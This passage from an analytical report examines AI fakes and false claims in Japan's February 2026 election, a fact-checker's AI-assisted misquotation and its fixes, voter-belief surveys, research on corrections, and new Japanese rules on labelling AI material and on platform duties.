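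The plan will take up a lot of a small newsroom's time. Under the new rules, JFC's 31 fact-checks and explainers on the February election would have needed at least 62 approvals from people who did not write them. The standard is not excessive. The Taiwan FactCheck Center requires at least three checkers, including a supervisor, to review each report before publication. But in a 12-day campaign, JFC may have to publish less or publish later. It has already abolished the mixed format and will write explainers only on extremely important subjects, when it has the staff and time.

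Most of the measures, including those on primary sources and editors, were in force by late November. JFC also published revised AI guidelines that month. The newsroom is due to report its progress to the committee in February 2027, a few months before the nationwide local elections, which are likely to be a proper test of the new rules.

JFC has not given up AI. In its activity report from early 2025, it listed slow adoption of AI among the disadvantages fact-checkers face against people who spread falsehoods. Its LINE account uses a chatbot from Meedan, a non-profit based in San Francisco, to answer users' questions from a database of JFC articles. JFC also planned to use AI in editing videos. The chatbot's risk differs from NotebookLM's because it directs people to articles that JFC has already published. It cannot be more reliable than those articles, one of which contained the Oishi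 statement for over four months.

### How much to hold against JFC

The short campaign explains some of this, since a small newsroom was trying to check six debates in one article. But the newsroom checked 15 statements against the videos in the nine days between the first extraction and publication, and checking one more would not have taken long. Its own explanation, that nobody had the job of editing the editor-in-chief, is more convincing than lack of time. That explanation also reflects worse on JFC, which could have fixed the problem before any election was called.

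The error was more serious because of its timing. The incident report acknowledges that publishing a statement that a party representative never made, during a campaign, risked hindering voters' judgment, and that the case damaged trust in JFC. The correction came months after the votes were counted.

The later disclosure deserves some credit, since few organisations would volunteer this much. The incident report names the tool, gives the instruction Furuta typed and identifies him as the author who skipped the check. It also covers the Fujita projection, an embarrassment that JFC cannot blame on software. JFC's newsletter of 29 November repeated the apology at the top, where subscribers would see it.

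JFC did not discover its own error, and the wider inquiry began because the committee insisted on it. The newsroom staff who wrote the incident report worked for Furuta, who was mainly responsible for the error. The committee's review partly makes up for that lack of independence. All nine measures change procedures, and none penalizes Furuta, although the committee has the power to recommend his dismissal.

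The case is weak evidence about the rest of JFC's election work. A typical JFC fact-check starts from a post that someone else published and links to the post or an archived copy, so readers can quickly confirm that someone made the claim. The debate article was unusual because AI helped choose the claims from long transcripts. Similar roundups would carry a similar risk, but a check of a fake poster would not.

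One known failure among 31 articles also doesn't establish an error rate, because the inquiry covered only the points that one persistent reader had raised about one article. A useful next step would be for someone outside the newsroom to check each quotation of a politician in the other election articles against its recording.

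## What is known of the effect on voters

There seems to be no study that connects a particular AI fake with actual votes. For the February 2026 election, one survey covers whether voters came across false claims and believed them. The evidence on whether fact-checks convince people comes mostly from experiments on other subjects.

### Five false claims

In a Toyo University survey, Morihiro Ogasawara asked 1,793 voters aged 18 to 79 about five false claims from the campaign. The survey ran online from the night of the vote until 10 February. According to *ボーターズ*, 51.4 percent of respondents had seen or heard at least one of the claims, 45.9 percent took at least one as fact, and 6.5 percent had passed one on, in conversation or on social media.

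| False claim | Met it | Believed it, of those who met it | Believed it, of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices are soaring because foreigners buy to speculate | 44.0% | 89.6% | 39% |
| Abolishing the government's agency for children would pay for tax cuts | 15.6% | 72.8% | 11% |
| AI generated the video of the crowd at a Chudo street speech | 11.8% | 67.0% | 8% |
| Chudo's co-leader Tetsuo Saito said that some things matter more than people | 10.7% | 72.9% | 8% |
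| The photograph of Takaichi's crowd shows the New Year's Eve countdown in Shibuya | 5.9% | 65.1% | 4% |
| At least one of the five | 51.4% | 89% | 45.9% |

The whole-number percentages were calculated from the published ones. Jiji Press reported that only around a quarter of respondents had encountered the apartment claim, but the 44.0 percent in the table is probably right. The survey counted 1,585 encounters in total, and the five claims add up to about 1,580 if the apartment figure is 44.0 percent, but only about 1,240 if it is a quarter.

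The apartment claim, a story about foreigners and house prices, accounts for about half of the encounters and more than half of the mistaken beliefs. Without it, the share of encounters in which people believed a false claim falls from 80 percent to about 70, which is still high.

### 65, 80 or 89 percent

The 79.9 percent in *ボーターズ* and the 89 percent come from the same survey but measure belief differently. The 79.9 percent is a share of encounters. People believed the claim in 1,267 of 1,585 cases, and someone who met three claims counts three times. The 89 percent is the share of people who believed at least one claim, among those who had met any.

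The 79.9 percent is calculated per encounter with a false claim, and the 89 percent per person. If a man saw both the apartment claim and the claim about Chudo's crowd but believed only the first, he would lower the 79.9 percent because he was wrong in one encounter out of two. He would still count fully towards the 89 percent because he believed at least one false claim. Jiji Press wrote that about 80 percent of voters who encountered false information took it as true, which treats a share of encounters as a share of voters.

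NHK reported a lower figure on 21 February, saying that more than 65 percent of respondents who came across false reports believed them. This probably comes from the lowest of the five rates, 65.1 percent for the Shibuya photograph. It is true of each claim separately but is a poor summary of all five.

### An older figure in the election coverage

During the campaign, The Decoder, drawing on The Japan Times, cited Shinichi Yamaguchi for a large survey in which 51.5 percent of people supposedly believed fake news was true. It gave no date for the survey, so readers could easily have assumed the figure was about the election.

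JFC's booklet uses the same figure, which comes from 国際大学GLOCOM's *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024). Yamaguchi is the first-listed author of the full report. The researchers ran the survey from 1 to 5 February 2024, two years before the election. They screened 20,000 people aged 15 to 69 and questioned 5,000 of them, including 3,700 who had encountered at least one of 15 false claims that spread in Japan in 2022 and 2023. The 51.5 percent is an average over the claims, weighted by how many people had encountered each one, so it too is a share of encounters.

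A later government survey produced a similar result. *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025) reports that people who had come across false claims thought them correct or probably correct 47.7 percent of the time, and wrong or probably wrong 26.7 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, they could not say.

These figures can't show whether voters have become easier to fool. Measured belief in false claims rose from about half to 80 percent in February 2026, but the claims were different, and unsure respondents may have been counted differently. Without the "don't know" answers, the share who believed the claims rises from 51.5 to 78 percent in the 2024 survey, almost the same as Ogasawara's figure, and to 64 percent in the government survey. Neither *ボーターズ* nor Jiji Press reports how many of Ogasawara's respondents were unsure.

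### What the survey cannot show

None of the five claims is an AI-made image or video, so the survey doesn't measure how many voters believed in the invented pensioners or any of the other AI fakes that fact-checkers found. It is better evidence of people disbelieving real pictures, since two of the claims cast doubt on real pictures of a crowd. JFC and other fact-checkers can't prevent that mistake by teaching people to be more suspicious.

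The survey also doesn't show that the campaign caused the beliefs, because Ogasawara questioned people only once, after the vote. Many of those who blamed foreigners for apartment prices may have thought so for years, and people are probably more likely to remember a post that agreed with their opinion. Some may have meant only that foreign buyers are one cause among several. To test whether the campaign changed beliefs, a researcher would have to question the same voters before and after it, or compare voters who saw the claim with similar voters who didn't.

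The published results also do not show whether believing that Saito had made the remark affected how respondents voted. A respondent who believed it could still have voted for Chudo, or might never have considered doing so.

### Television

People most often reported seeing the false claims on television. According to Jiji Press, 32.7 percent said they had seen false information there, compared with 22.7 percent on news websites and apps and 20.0 percent on social media. People who saw the claims on television were also the most likely to believe them, at 84.9 percent, compared with 82.4 percent of those who heard them from family and friends.

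Ogasawara said television news might have helped spread the claims, and asked broadcasters to report the results of fact-checks carefully. NHK reported that he also thought some of the claims came from candidates' own speeches and posts, which others had probably passed on without checking. This is plausible, because viewers hear a party leader's false statement in a live debate before any checker can react, and they expect a party leader to be well informed.

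The high rate of belief for television may reflect which claims people saw there. House prices are an ordinary subject for television news, so the apartment claim may have made up a large share of those encounters, and nearly 90 percent of people believed it wherever they saw it. Television would then have a high rate even if its reporting was no more misleading than a website. Some viewers may also have seen a report that refuted a claim and remembered only the claim.

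Other Japanese research is more favourable to television. Chuo University's *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響* (2026) found that people who watched television news were better at judging false information, and suggests that warnings in the programmes had helped. GLOCOM's 2024 survey found that people who spent more time with television and newspapers were less likely to pass on false claims. These findings, like Ogasawara's, are correlations. They give little reason to blame broadcasters, though his result suggests that a response aimed only at social media would miss many of the people who believed these stories.

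### Whether corrections work

GLOCOM also ran an experiment on fact-checks. The researchers showed people a false claim about Covid-19 vaccines and kept only those who failed to recognise it as false. They split these participants into four groups, which read a fact-check from the government, one from BuzzFeed Japan, one from the mass media, or nothing. All the participants then judged the claim again.

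Among those who had read the government's article, 49.7 percent now gave the right answer, compared with 53.9 percent for BuzzFeed's article and 58.8 percent for the mass media's. GLOCOM concluded that fact-checks are highly effective. The result is encouraging, but the participants were given an article and answered soon afterwards. Voters have to find the article first, and may feel more strongly about a party than about a vaccine.

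More recent experiments found a risk in corrections. For Nagoya Institute of Technology's *誤情報対策における訂正のリスク* (2026), researchers gave about 7,400 people short news reports of events such as a train derailment. Some versions blamed the accident on speeding, and some had a follow-up saying that investigators had ruled speeding out. Each participant then did an unrelated task and chose the cause of the accident from five options, including that it had not yet been established.

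Far fewer people chose speeding once they had read that the report blaming it was wrong, but they still chose it more often than people who had read nothing about speeding. Psychologists have known of this lingering effect since the 1990s. The new finding is that people who read only the retraction also chose speeding more often than those who had read nothing about it, and about as often as those who had read both the false report and its retraction. The pattern was the same a week later.

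The researchers attribute this to people's desire to know why something happened. In their view, if a report leaves the cause open, people rely on whatever cause it mentions, even one it denies. In a further experiment, the team added the true explanation, for instance that the train's controls had failed, which reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it.

An election fact-check reaches both people who already know the false claim and people who don't. Nearly nine in ten of Ogasawara's respondents had never come across the claim about Chudo's crowd, so a television report that only denied it would have introduced it to about seven viewers for every one who already knew it. The experiments dealt with the causes of accidents, and it isn't clear that a denial has the same effect when the claim is about a fake quotation. But the most widespread claim of the campaign, that foreigners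 were pushing up apartment prices, was about a cause, so a check that only called it false would have left readers wondering what was pushing prices up.

JFC often supplies an alternative explanation. In September 2026 it checked a post claiming that the Tokyo government subsidised the building of mosques, which people had reposted more than 15,000 times. According to JFC's newsletter, the headline of the check suggested that the claim came from confusion with grants for prayer rooms for foreign visitors. An explanation is usually available for AI fakes too, because "someone made this with AI" explains why the picture exists. It is missing when JFC rates a claim "baseless", as it did with the rumour of terrorism in Kumamoto, because nobody knew the real cause at the time.

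A small label has less effect than an article. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026) tested video warnings on 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. The discreet labels that platforms now mostly use for AI material did little to make viewers more wary.

### How many people read them

Fact-checks can help only the voters who see them, and in GLOCOM's February 2024 survey, 8.9 percent of respondents had ever visited any of the Japanese fact-checking sites listed. JFC was well ahead of the others, at 6.5 percent. The share who had visited one fell steadily with age, though older people are much more likely to vote.

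There seems to be no public figure for how many voters read JFC's 25 election checks. The 6.5 percent figure dates from two years before the election and leaves out people who read JFC articles on Yahoo! News but never visited JFC's site. JFC's reach in 2026 was probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to match the audience for election videos, which drew 2.8 billion views on YouTube alone.

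Readership is low despite public support for fact-checking. In a Yomiuri Shimbun survey from before the election, 82 percent had high expectations of news organisations that fact-check election material on social media, and 91 percent worried that false information could influence results, according to Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025).

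### The benefits Furuta claims

Furuta's slides list five benefits of fact-checking. It slows the spread of a false claim, prevents the claim from returning, fills gaps in search results, provides teaching material and gives public debate a factual basis.

The claim that fact-checks slow the spread of false posts is the most important for an election and the hardest to test. Reposts fall after a few days anyway, so a drop after JFC publishes an article is weak evidence that the article caused it. A proper test would compare posts that JFC checked with similar posts that it did not, which would require detailed data from the platforms.

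JFC's own articles are evidence against the claim about prevention, at least in its simple form. In its article on local elections, JFC wrote that it had checked false claims at every election and that similar ones kept spreading in new forms. Eighteen days after JFC published its check of the fake Koja poster, somebody posted a similar fake in which Saitama governor Motohiro Ono promised to make the prefecture the best in Japan for foreigners to live in. His real slogan doesn't mention foreigners. People reposted the fake more than 11,000 times.

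The old story that the governor of Miyagi was promoting burial without cremation also came back in December. JFC argued that such claims gradually gain influence if nobody answers them. That may be right, and the claims might have come back stronger without the earlier checks. Earlier checks also have a more modest benefit that is easier to defend, since the checker already has the evidence when a claim comes back and can answer within hours.

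The argument about search results has some support. Furuta says that a fact-check usually ranks above the false claim when someone searches for it. GLOCOM interviewed five people who had once shared false information but now verified what they read, and fact-checking sites were among the sources they found by searching. Finding a fact-check this way helps voters who already have doubts. But search habits are changing, and JFC's newsletter cites an August 2026 survey in which 52 percent of respondents used generative AI to look things up. If a chatbot answers the question, whether it uses JFC's article matters more than where the article ranks in search results.

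A GLOCOM survey found that about 9 percent of people who had learned how to verify information said they normally never checked it, compared with about 31 percent of those who had not. But people who choose to learn may already have been more careful. The survey also found that people who rated themselves as good critical thinkers were worse at recognising false claims and more likely to spread them, so a course that mainly raises confidence could do harm.

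Fact-checks help public debate indirectly, though this does not help a voter who believed an AI fake in February. Furuta and his critics have a count of AI fakes to argue about only because of the 96 articles from the campaign.

### Why short videos outrun the checks

Furuta's reasons in *ボーターズ* are that short videos leave out context, recommendation software spreads them quickly, and checkers have to transcribe them first. The missing context matters most when someone has cut a speech. The sentence that would have changed the meaning may have come just after the cut, and a viewer who sees a candidate say something outrageous gets angry before having time to confirm it. The checker has to find the whole speech to show what is missing, and the article is longer and less exciting than the clip.

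Recommendation software is unlikely to help a correction reach as many viewers as the fake did. Someone who has watched cheerful clips of Takaichi will probably be shown more of them rather than a fact-check of one.

JFC also has to find the false clips. Even at one minute each, the roughly 90,000 election videos on YouTube would take 1,500 hours to watch, or about 94 eight-hour days for each of JFC's two full-time staff, compared with an official campaign of 12 days.

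Software can transcribe speech much faster than people can, which should help, but people still need to watch the passages that matter. When JFC used AI on debate transcripts, the AI produced a quotation that nobody had spoken.

### The result

Furuta's inference that foreign influence operations did not decide the election works fairly well for the China-linked accounts, because they opposed the side that won. It doesn't work for the fakes that praised Takaichi, or for the far larger number of genuine but flattering clips. These favored the winning side, and a landslide is consistent with their having had a large effect or none.

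An exit poll provides a little more evidence. Jiji Press' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions* (2026) reports that 42.7 percent of voters used information from social media and video sites to choose a party, down 4.2 points from July 2025. Of these voters, 37.9 percent voted for the LDP, compared with the party's 36.7 percent share of the whole proportional vote, in which people choose a party instead of a local candidate. If online material had been the main cause of the LDP's victory, the gap would probably be wider.

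The comparison is rough because people who rely on social media are probably younger than average, and the LDP did worse among the young in the polling that the political scientist Masao Matsumoto describes in *ボーターズ*. Videos could therefore have helped the LDP even if its result among social media users was only average. Chudo's share among people who rely on social media was only 8.9 percent, about half its share of the whole vote, but this may be because its supporters were mostly old rather than because of false information.

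The landslide also has good explanations that don't involve fakes. The Jiji Press commentator Masamitsu Takahashi points to Takaichi's popularity and how she turned the election into a vote of confidence in herself. The LDP's proportional vote was only about two points higher than in 2021, and it won so many seats partly because several opposition candidates split the vote in the single-member districts. Chudo received 18.2 percent of the proportional vote, while the two parties behind it received about 32 percent combined in 2024. Takahashi thinks many liberal voters left because the new party had softened its positions on security law and nuclear power to suit Komeito.

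None of this rules out a smaller effect. GLOCOM's report cites earlier research by Yamaguchi suggesting that political falsehoods easily change the minds of weak supporters, and 45 percent of the voters in Matsumoto's polling supported no party. A few hundred such voters could decide who wins a close district, but it is not known whether that happened anywhere in February.

False claims can also affect a campaign without changing its result, because candidates have to spend time answering them. Yamamoto (2026) writes in *Efforts to Examine Misinformation and Disinformation Circulated during the Miyagi Gubernatorial Election* that false information and smears had a major influence on the candidates' campaigns in October 2025.

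JFC was similarly careful about the election for governor of Okinawa on 13 September 2026. A week after the vote, it wrote in its newsletter that there was so far no data showing that false claims, abuse or AI deepfakes had decided the outcome.

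## What Furuta proposes beyond fact-checking, and the objections

Furuta regards fact-checking as treatment for symptoms. In his June 2026 essay for *ボーターズ No. 92*, he defends fact-checking but writes that it cannot contain the large volume of AI fakes by itself. Fact-checkers can act only once a false video exists, so he also wants Japan to change the conditions that let such videos spread.

Furuta suggests regulating the algorithms platforms use to recommend posts, requiring AI fakes to be detected and disclosed, and teaching more media literacy in schools. His essay describes each proposal in only a few words, though the details matter a lot.

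### Recommendations and payments

A rule on recommendations could require platforms to provide a feed that ignores users' viewing history, or to rank official sites and news reports higher during a campaign. Furuta doesn't choose between such options. Ranking some sources higher would require somebody to decide which ones deserve it, while a feed that ignores viewing history would treat true and false videos alike, so nobody would have to judge them.

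Takeshi Sasaki, who heads the association that publishes the magazine, writes in *ボーターズ No. 93* (2026) that many people see the link between views and advertising income as the main problem. Some have proposed stopping payments for the whole campaign. The Noto earthquake was the first big Japanese disaster after X began paying users for views. Yuya Shibuya, who sits with Furuta on a panel advising Miyagi prefecture, says that about 85 percent of the copied posts after the earthquake came from accounts whose owners apparently did not speak Japanese.

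If all payments for election videos stopped, no one would have to judge which ones are true. Honest clip-makers would lose income too, though they could still post. Ending payments would do little to deter admirers, pranksters or foreign operations, because they don't need the money.

### Detection, labels and schools

Compulsory detection would depend on detectors that make mistakes. If nearly all of February's roughly 90,000 election videos on YouTube were real, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of real videos would mislabel almost 900 of them.

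Disclosure is easier to require by law because people know how they made their videos. A determined liar will leave the label off, but a platform could then remove the fake for breaking the labelling rule, without deciding whether its message was true.

The doubts about school programmes raised at the Miyagi panel's meeting on 25 May 2026 were practical. The panel's chair, Masahiro Sogabe, who also chairs JFC's steering committee, asked why such programmes always go to schools when older people spread falsehoods too. An official from Tottori prefecture agreed and said schools are easier to reach. Furuta said JFC constantly struggles to measure how well its teaching works, and asked whether Tottori planned to follow up with participants. The official said pupils had understood more after the lessons, but he had no good way to measure the effect on the wider public.

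### The European and South Korean models

One of Furuta's two foreign examples is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which he says requires companies such as Google, Meta, TikTok and X to act against disinformation or face huge fines. Sasaki gives the ceiling as 6 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company that takes in 100 billion euros a year could be fined up to 6 billion.

The act does not forbid people to post falsehoods, however. Its preamble treats disinformation separately from illegal content, according to a March 2026 report by PwC for Japan's communications ministry. When the largest platforms assess the risks their services pose to society, they should pay particular attention to how those services amplify misleading material, even if it is legal. The act thus targets the spread of falsehoods more than the falsehoods themselves, which is close to what Furuta wants.

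The European Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay 120 million euros for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate register of advertisements and failure to give researchers access to public data. Officials did not have to decide whether any post was true, so the fine is poor evidence of how the act works against election fakes.

South Korea is much stricter. Its election law bans realistic AI-made sound, images and video in campaigning from 90 days before the vote, even if they are labeled. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The rule applied to the presidential election of June 2025 and the local elections of June 2026.

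A 90-day ban would have suited Japan's lower house election poorly, because it would have had to start on 10 November 2025, two months before the first reports that Takaichi was considering a dissolution. It would suit local elections better, because their dates are predictable.

### What the law required in February, and what changes

Japan had neither kind of rule in February 2026. Its election law made it an offence to publish falsehoods about a candidate to prevent that candidate's election, which hardly covers an invented pensioner praising a candidate. Japan also did not require anyone to label AI material.

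Large platforms already had to provide a way to request removals, answer requests within a set period and publish their removal standards, according to a summary from Osaka prefecture. These duties protect people whose rights a post infringes, for instance by defaming them. Tottori's official told the Miyagi panel that AI-made pictures of earthquake damage therefore fell outside the law. The flattering street interviews probably did too, since they defamed nobody.

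In May 2026, nine parties, including the LDP and the Centrist Reform Alliance, agreed on new duties for platforms, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Oblige Social Media Operators to Combat Fake Info* (2026) reported. Parliament amended the election law and the platform law on 13 July. The ministry's outline gives 1 March 2027 as the starting date.

| | February 2026 | From 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos in online campaign material | No label required | Whoever distributes them must label them |
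| Social media users | No general duty concerning falsehoods about candidates | Must not harm the fairness of an election with false or distorted claims about candidates |
| Large platforms | Handle removal requests and publish their standards | Must also reduce harm to elections and report on this every year |
| Paper posters on official boards | Must show the candidate's name and keep to a standard of dignity | The AI label rule does not apply |

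The label rule exempts minor edits and pictures that nobody would mistake for a real recording, such as cartoons. According to the ministry's fuller summary, the rule covers material meant to prevent someone's election only between the official opening of the campaign and election day. An attack video posted the evening before the campaign opens would apparently need no label.

Sound is another gap, because the rule refers to images and video. Noriyuki Hayashi of Nihon University, also writing in *ボーターズ*, recalls the automated phone calls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote. Such a recording would seem to fall outside the Japanese rule. A clip of an invented pensioner would arguably fall outside it too, if its maker wanted advertising income and had no interest in the campaign.

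The new duties carry no penalties, and platforms choose their own measures. A parliamentary resolution suggests cutting off payments to users who break a platform's terms and prioritizing reliable sources such as official websites, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026). Ichiro Aisawa, an LDP lawmaker who co-sponsored the bills, argued that public opinion and users' choice of platform would encourage companies to act. Sasaki thinks few people can be that optimistic. His doubt seems justified, since viewers go to YouTube for its videos and are unlikely to leave over an annual report on election safeguards.

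Furuta has got part of what he asked for. The law now requires disclosure, but Japan has only recommended changes to what platforms promote and has not adopted fines like Europe's.

### The faces of Amagasaki

On 15 November 2026, the city of Amagasaki, near Osaka, held a by-election for one council seat. Twelve candidates stood, and at least four of their official posters showed men who appeared to be AI-made, one of them with tattooed arms. An election official who had met one candidate, Hiroyoshi Hara, told Kansai TV that the man on Hara's poster looked nothing like him.

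The city's election commission could not order the posters down because, it said, freedom of expression prevented it from calling a photograph inappropriate. Parliament had amended the law after people filled poster boards with indecent pictures during Tokyo's 2024 election for governor. The amendment requires posters to show the candidate's name clearly and forbids content that damages others' reputations, offends public morals or advertises products. It does not require the candidate's own face. The Kobe Shimbun noted that the law requires dignity but sets no concrete standards for it.

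Hikoharu Konishi, a former member of the prefectural assembly, or his secretary had registered all four candidates. When the commission asked for the candidates to appear in person or send copies of their identity documents, Konishi replied that he found the exchange unpleasant. He told Kansai TV that the pictures were AI-generated and only illustrative.

Public money covered up to about 610,000 yen of each candidate's poster costs, or about 2.4 million yen for all four. The head of a company that makes election posters suspected that somebody could profit by claiming the full amount for a picture that cost almost nothing. Konishi answered that the contractor's business was separate from the candidates' and that the commission had approved everything. All four lost, but each won enough votes to get back a 300,000 yen deposit.

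The new label rule would not have helped in Amagasaki, because it covers only material that people distribute online. Fact-checking would not have helped much either, because the misleading posters were the official ones. In Okinawa, by contrast, JFC could ask Koja's campaign whether a poster was genuine.

Parliament could extend the label rule to paper, or require that any realistic face on a poster belong to the candidate. Either rule would need an exception for ordinary retouching, such as the poster company's use of AI to remove the reflection of a fluorescent light from a candidate's glasses.

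### Who would decide what is false

Furuta raised the censorship objection himself in slides for the Miyagi panel, which first met on 16 February 2026, eight days after the lower house election. He asked who would find suspicious posts, who would select claims, who would verify the posts, who would answer critics, and how far, if at all, public bodies should be involved. He left these questions open.

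The panel comes closest to answering them in its draft opinion of 1 September, which keeps official intervention to the necessary minimum and leaves verification to private organisations. The draft records a warning that an election commission might appear to be helping one party if it checked facts. It also records a view, from the panel's hearing of news organisations, that officials should not call particular posts false. The prefecture would instead monitor social media, publish its own information faster and meet journalists and fact-checkers to find out what they need.

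Tottori already works roughly this way. Its staff do not fact-check, and they generally prefer to add official information rather than attack individual posts. They leave disputes between candidates alone, but would respond to a rumour that a polling station had closed. After an earthquake in January 2026, they found what appeared to be AI-made pictures of a huge crack in the prefecture's sand dunes and warned the public the same day.

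This is a sensible division of labour for a prefecture. It helps less against invented quotations, because no public record can settle what a candidate said at a street corner. Private checkers have to do that work, but they have few staff and face accusations of bias. One view at the hearing was that local news organisations could work together in Miyagi, while another was that they might damage one another's credibility by doing so.

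Governments elsewhere have retreated from a larger role. According to the PwC report, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a disinformation board in April 2022 and shut it down that August, after critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Australia's government dropped a 2024 bill against misinformation. Sasaki adds that the United States has called Europe's digital rules censorship and threatened tariffs over them, and that Japan held back on regulation and fines partly because of the delicate international situation.

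Rules for platforms do not remove the problem, because they leave the decisions to company staff. If a company faces a large fine for leaving a fake up and no penalty for deleting a real video, it will tend to delete both. Without a fine, it may do very little. Hayashi proposes limiting the rules to serious dangers, such as impersonation and lies that stop people voting, so that they do not deter legitimate criticism.

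### Jokes, honest uses and the burden on platforms

A broad ban would also catch harmless material. Japan's label rule leaves more room for satire than South Korea's law, since a realistic clip of dancing politicians may stay online with a label and a cartoon needs no label. But the duty to label falls on whoever distributes the material, so it seems to cover someone who crops out the label and reposts the clip, even though that person may not know that AI was involved.

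Candidates can also use AI honestly. Hayashi mentions automatic subtitles, translation and systems that answer voters' questions about policy. These are most helpful to small campaigns, which cannot pay people to do the same work.

The burden on platforms depends on the measure required. Suspending payments is easy to administer, whereas examining every video for signs of AI takes a lot of work and produces mistakes. Shibuya wants platforms to give outside researchers data and disclose how their algorithms work. That would also be a burden, but it could answer Furuta's question to Tottori about whether any of these efforts make a difference.

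### Spring 2027

The amendments will face their first large test in the nationwide local elections of April 2027. Furuta writes that these will be the first such elections since false information became a full-scale problem, and he expects fact-checkers to fall behind with so many short campaigns running at once.

He is right that most of the campaigns will be short. The official campaign lasts nine days for a prefectural assembly, seven for an ordinary city and five for a town or village. Only the campaigns for governor (17 days) and for mayor of the largest cities (14 days) are longer than February's 12-day campaign. JFC published its check of the Koja poster five days after the post appeared, a delay that would take up most of a city campaign and all of a town or village one.

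JFC's preference for claims that affect many people will also put small places at a disadvantage. A fake about a council candidate may reach only a few thousand people and never qualify for a check, even though a few dozen votes can decide the seat. Local newspapers are better placed to notice such a fake, as the Ryukyu Shimpo was in Okinawa, but they will have many contests to cover at once.

Some falsehoods will be the same everywhere. Furuta writes in the August issue of *ボーターズ* that claims of election fraud spread at every election. In the same issue, Musashi, whose machines sort ballots in about 1,200 municipalities, complains of repeated false stories that the machines are rigged. JFC can answer that story once for all of those places before the campaigns start, but it cannot prepare an answer to a made-up remark that somebody will attribute to a village candidate in April.
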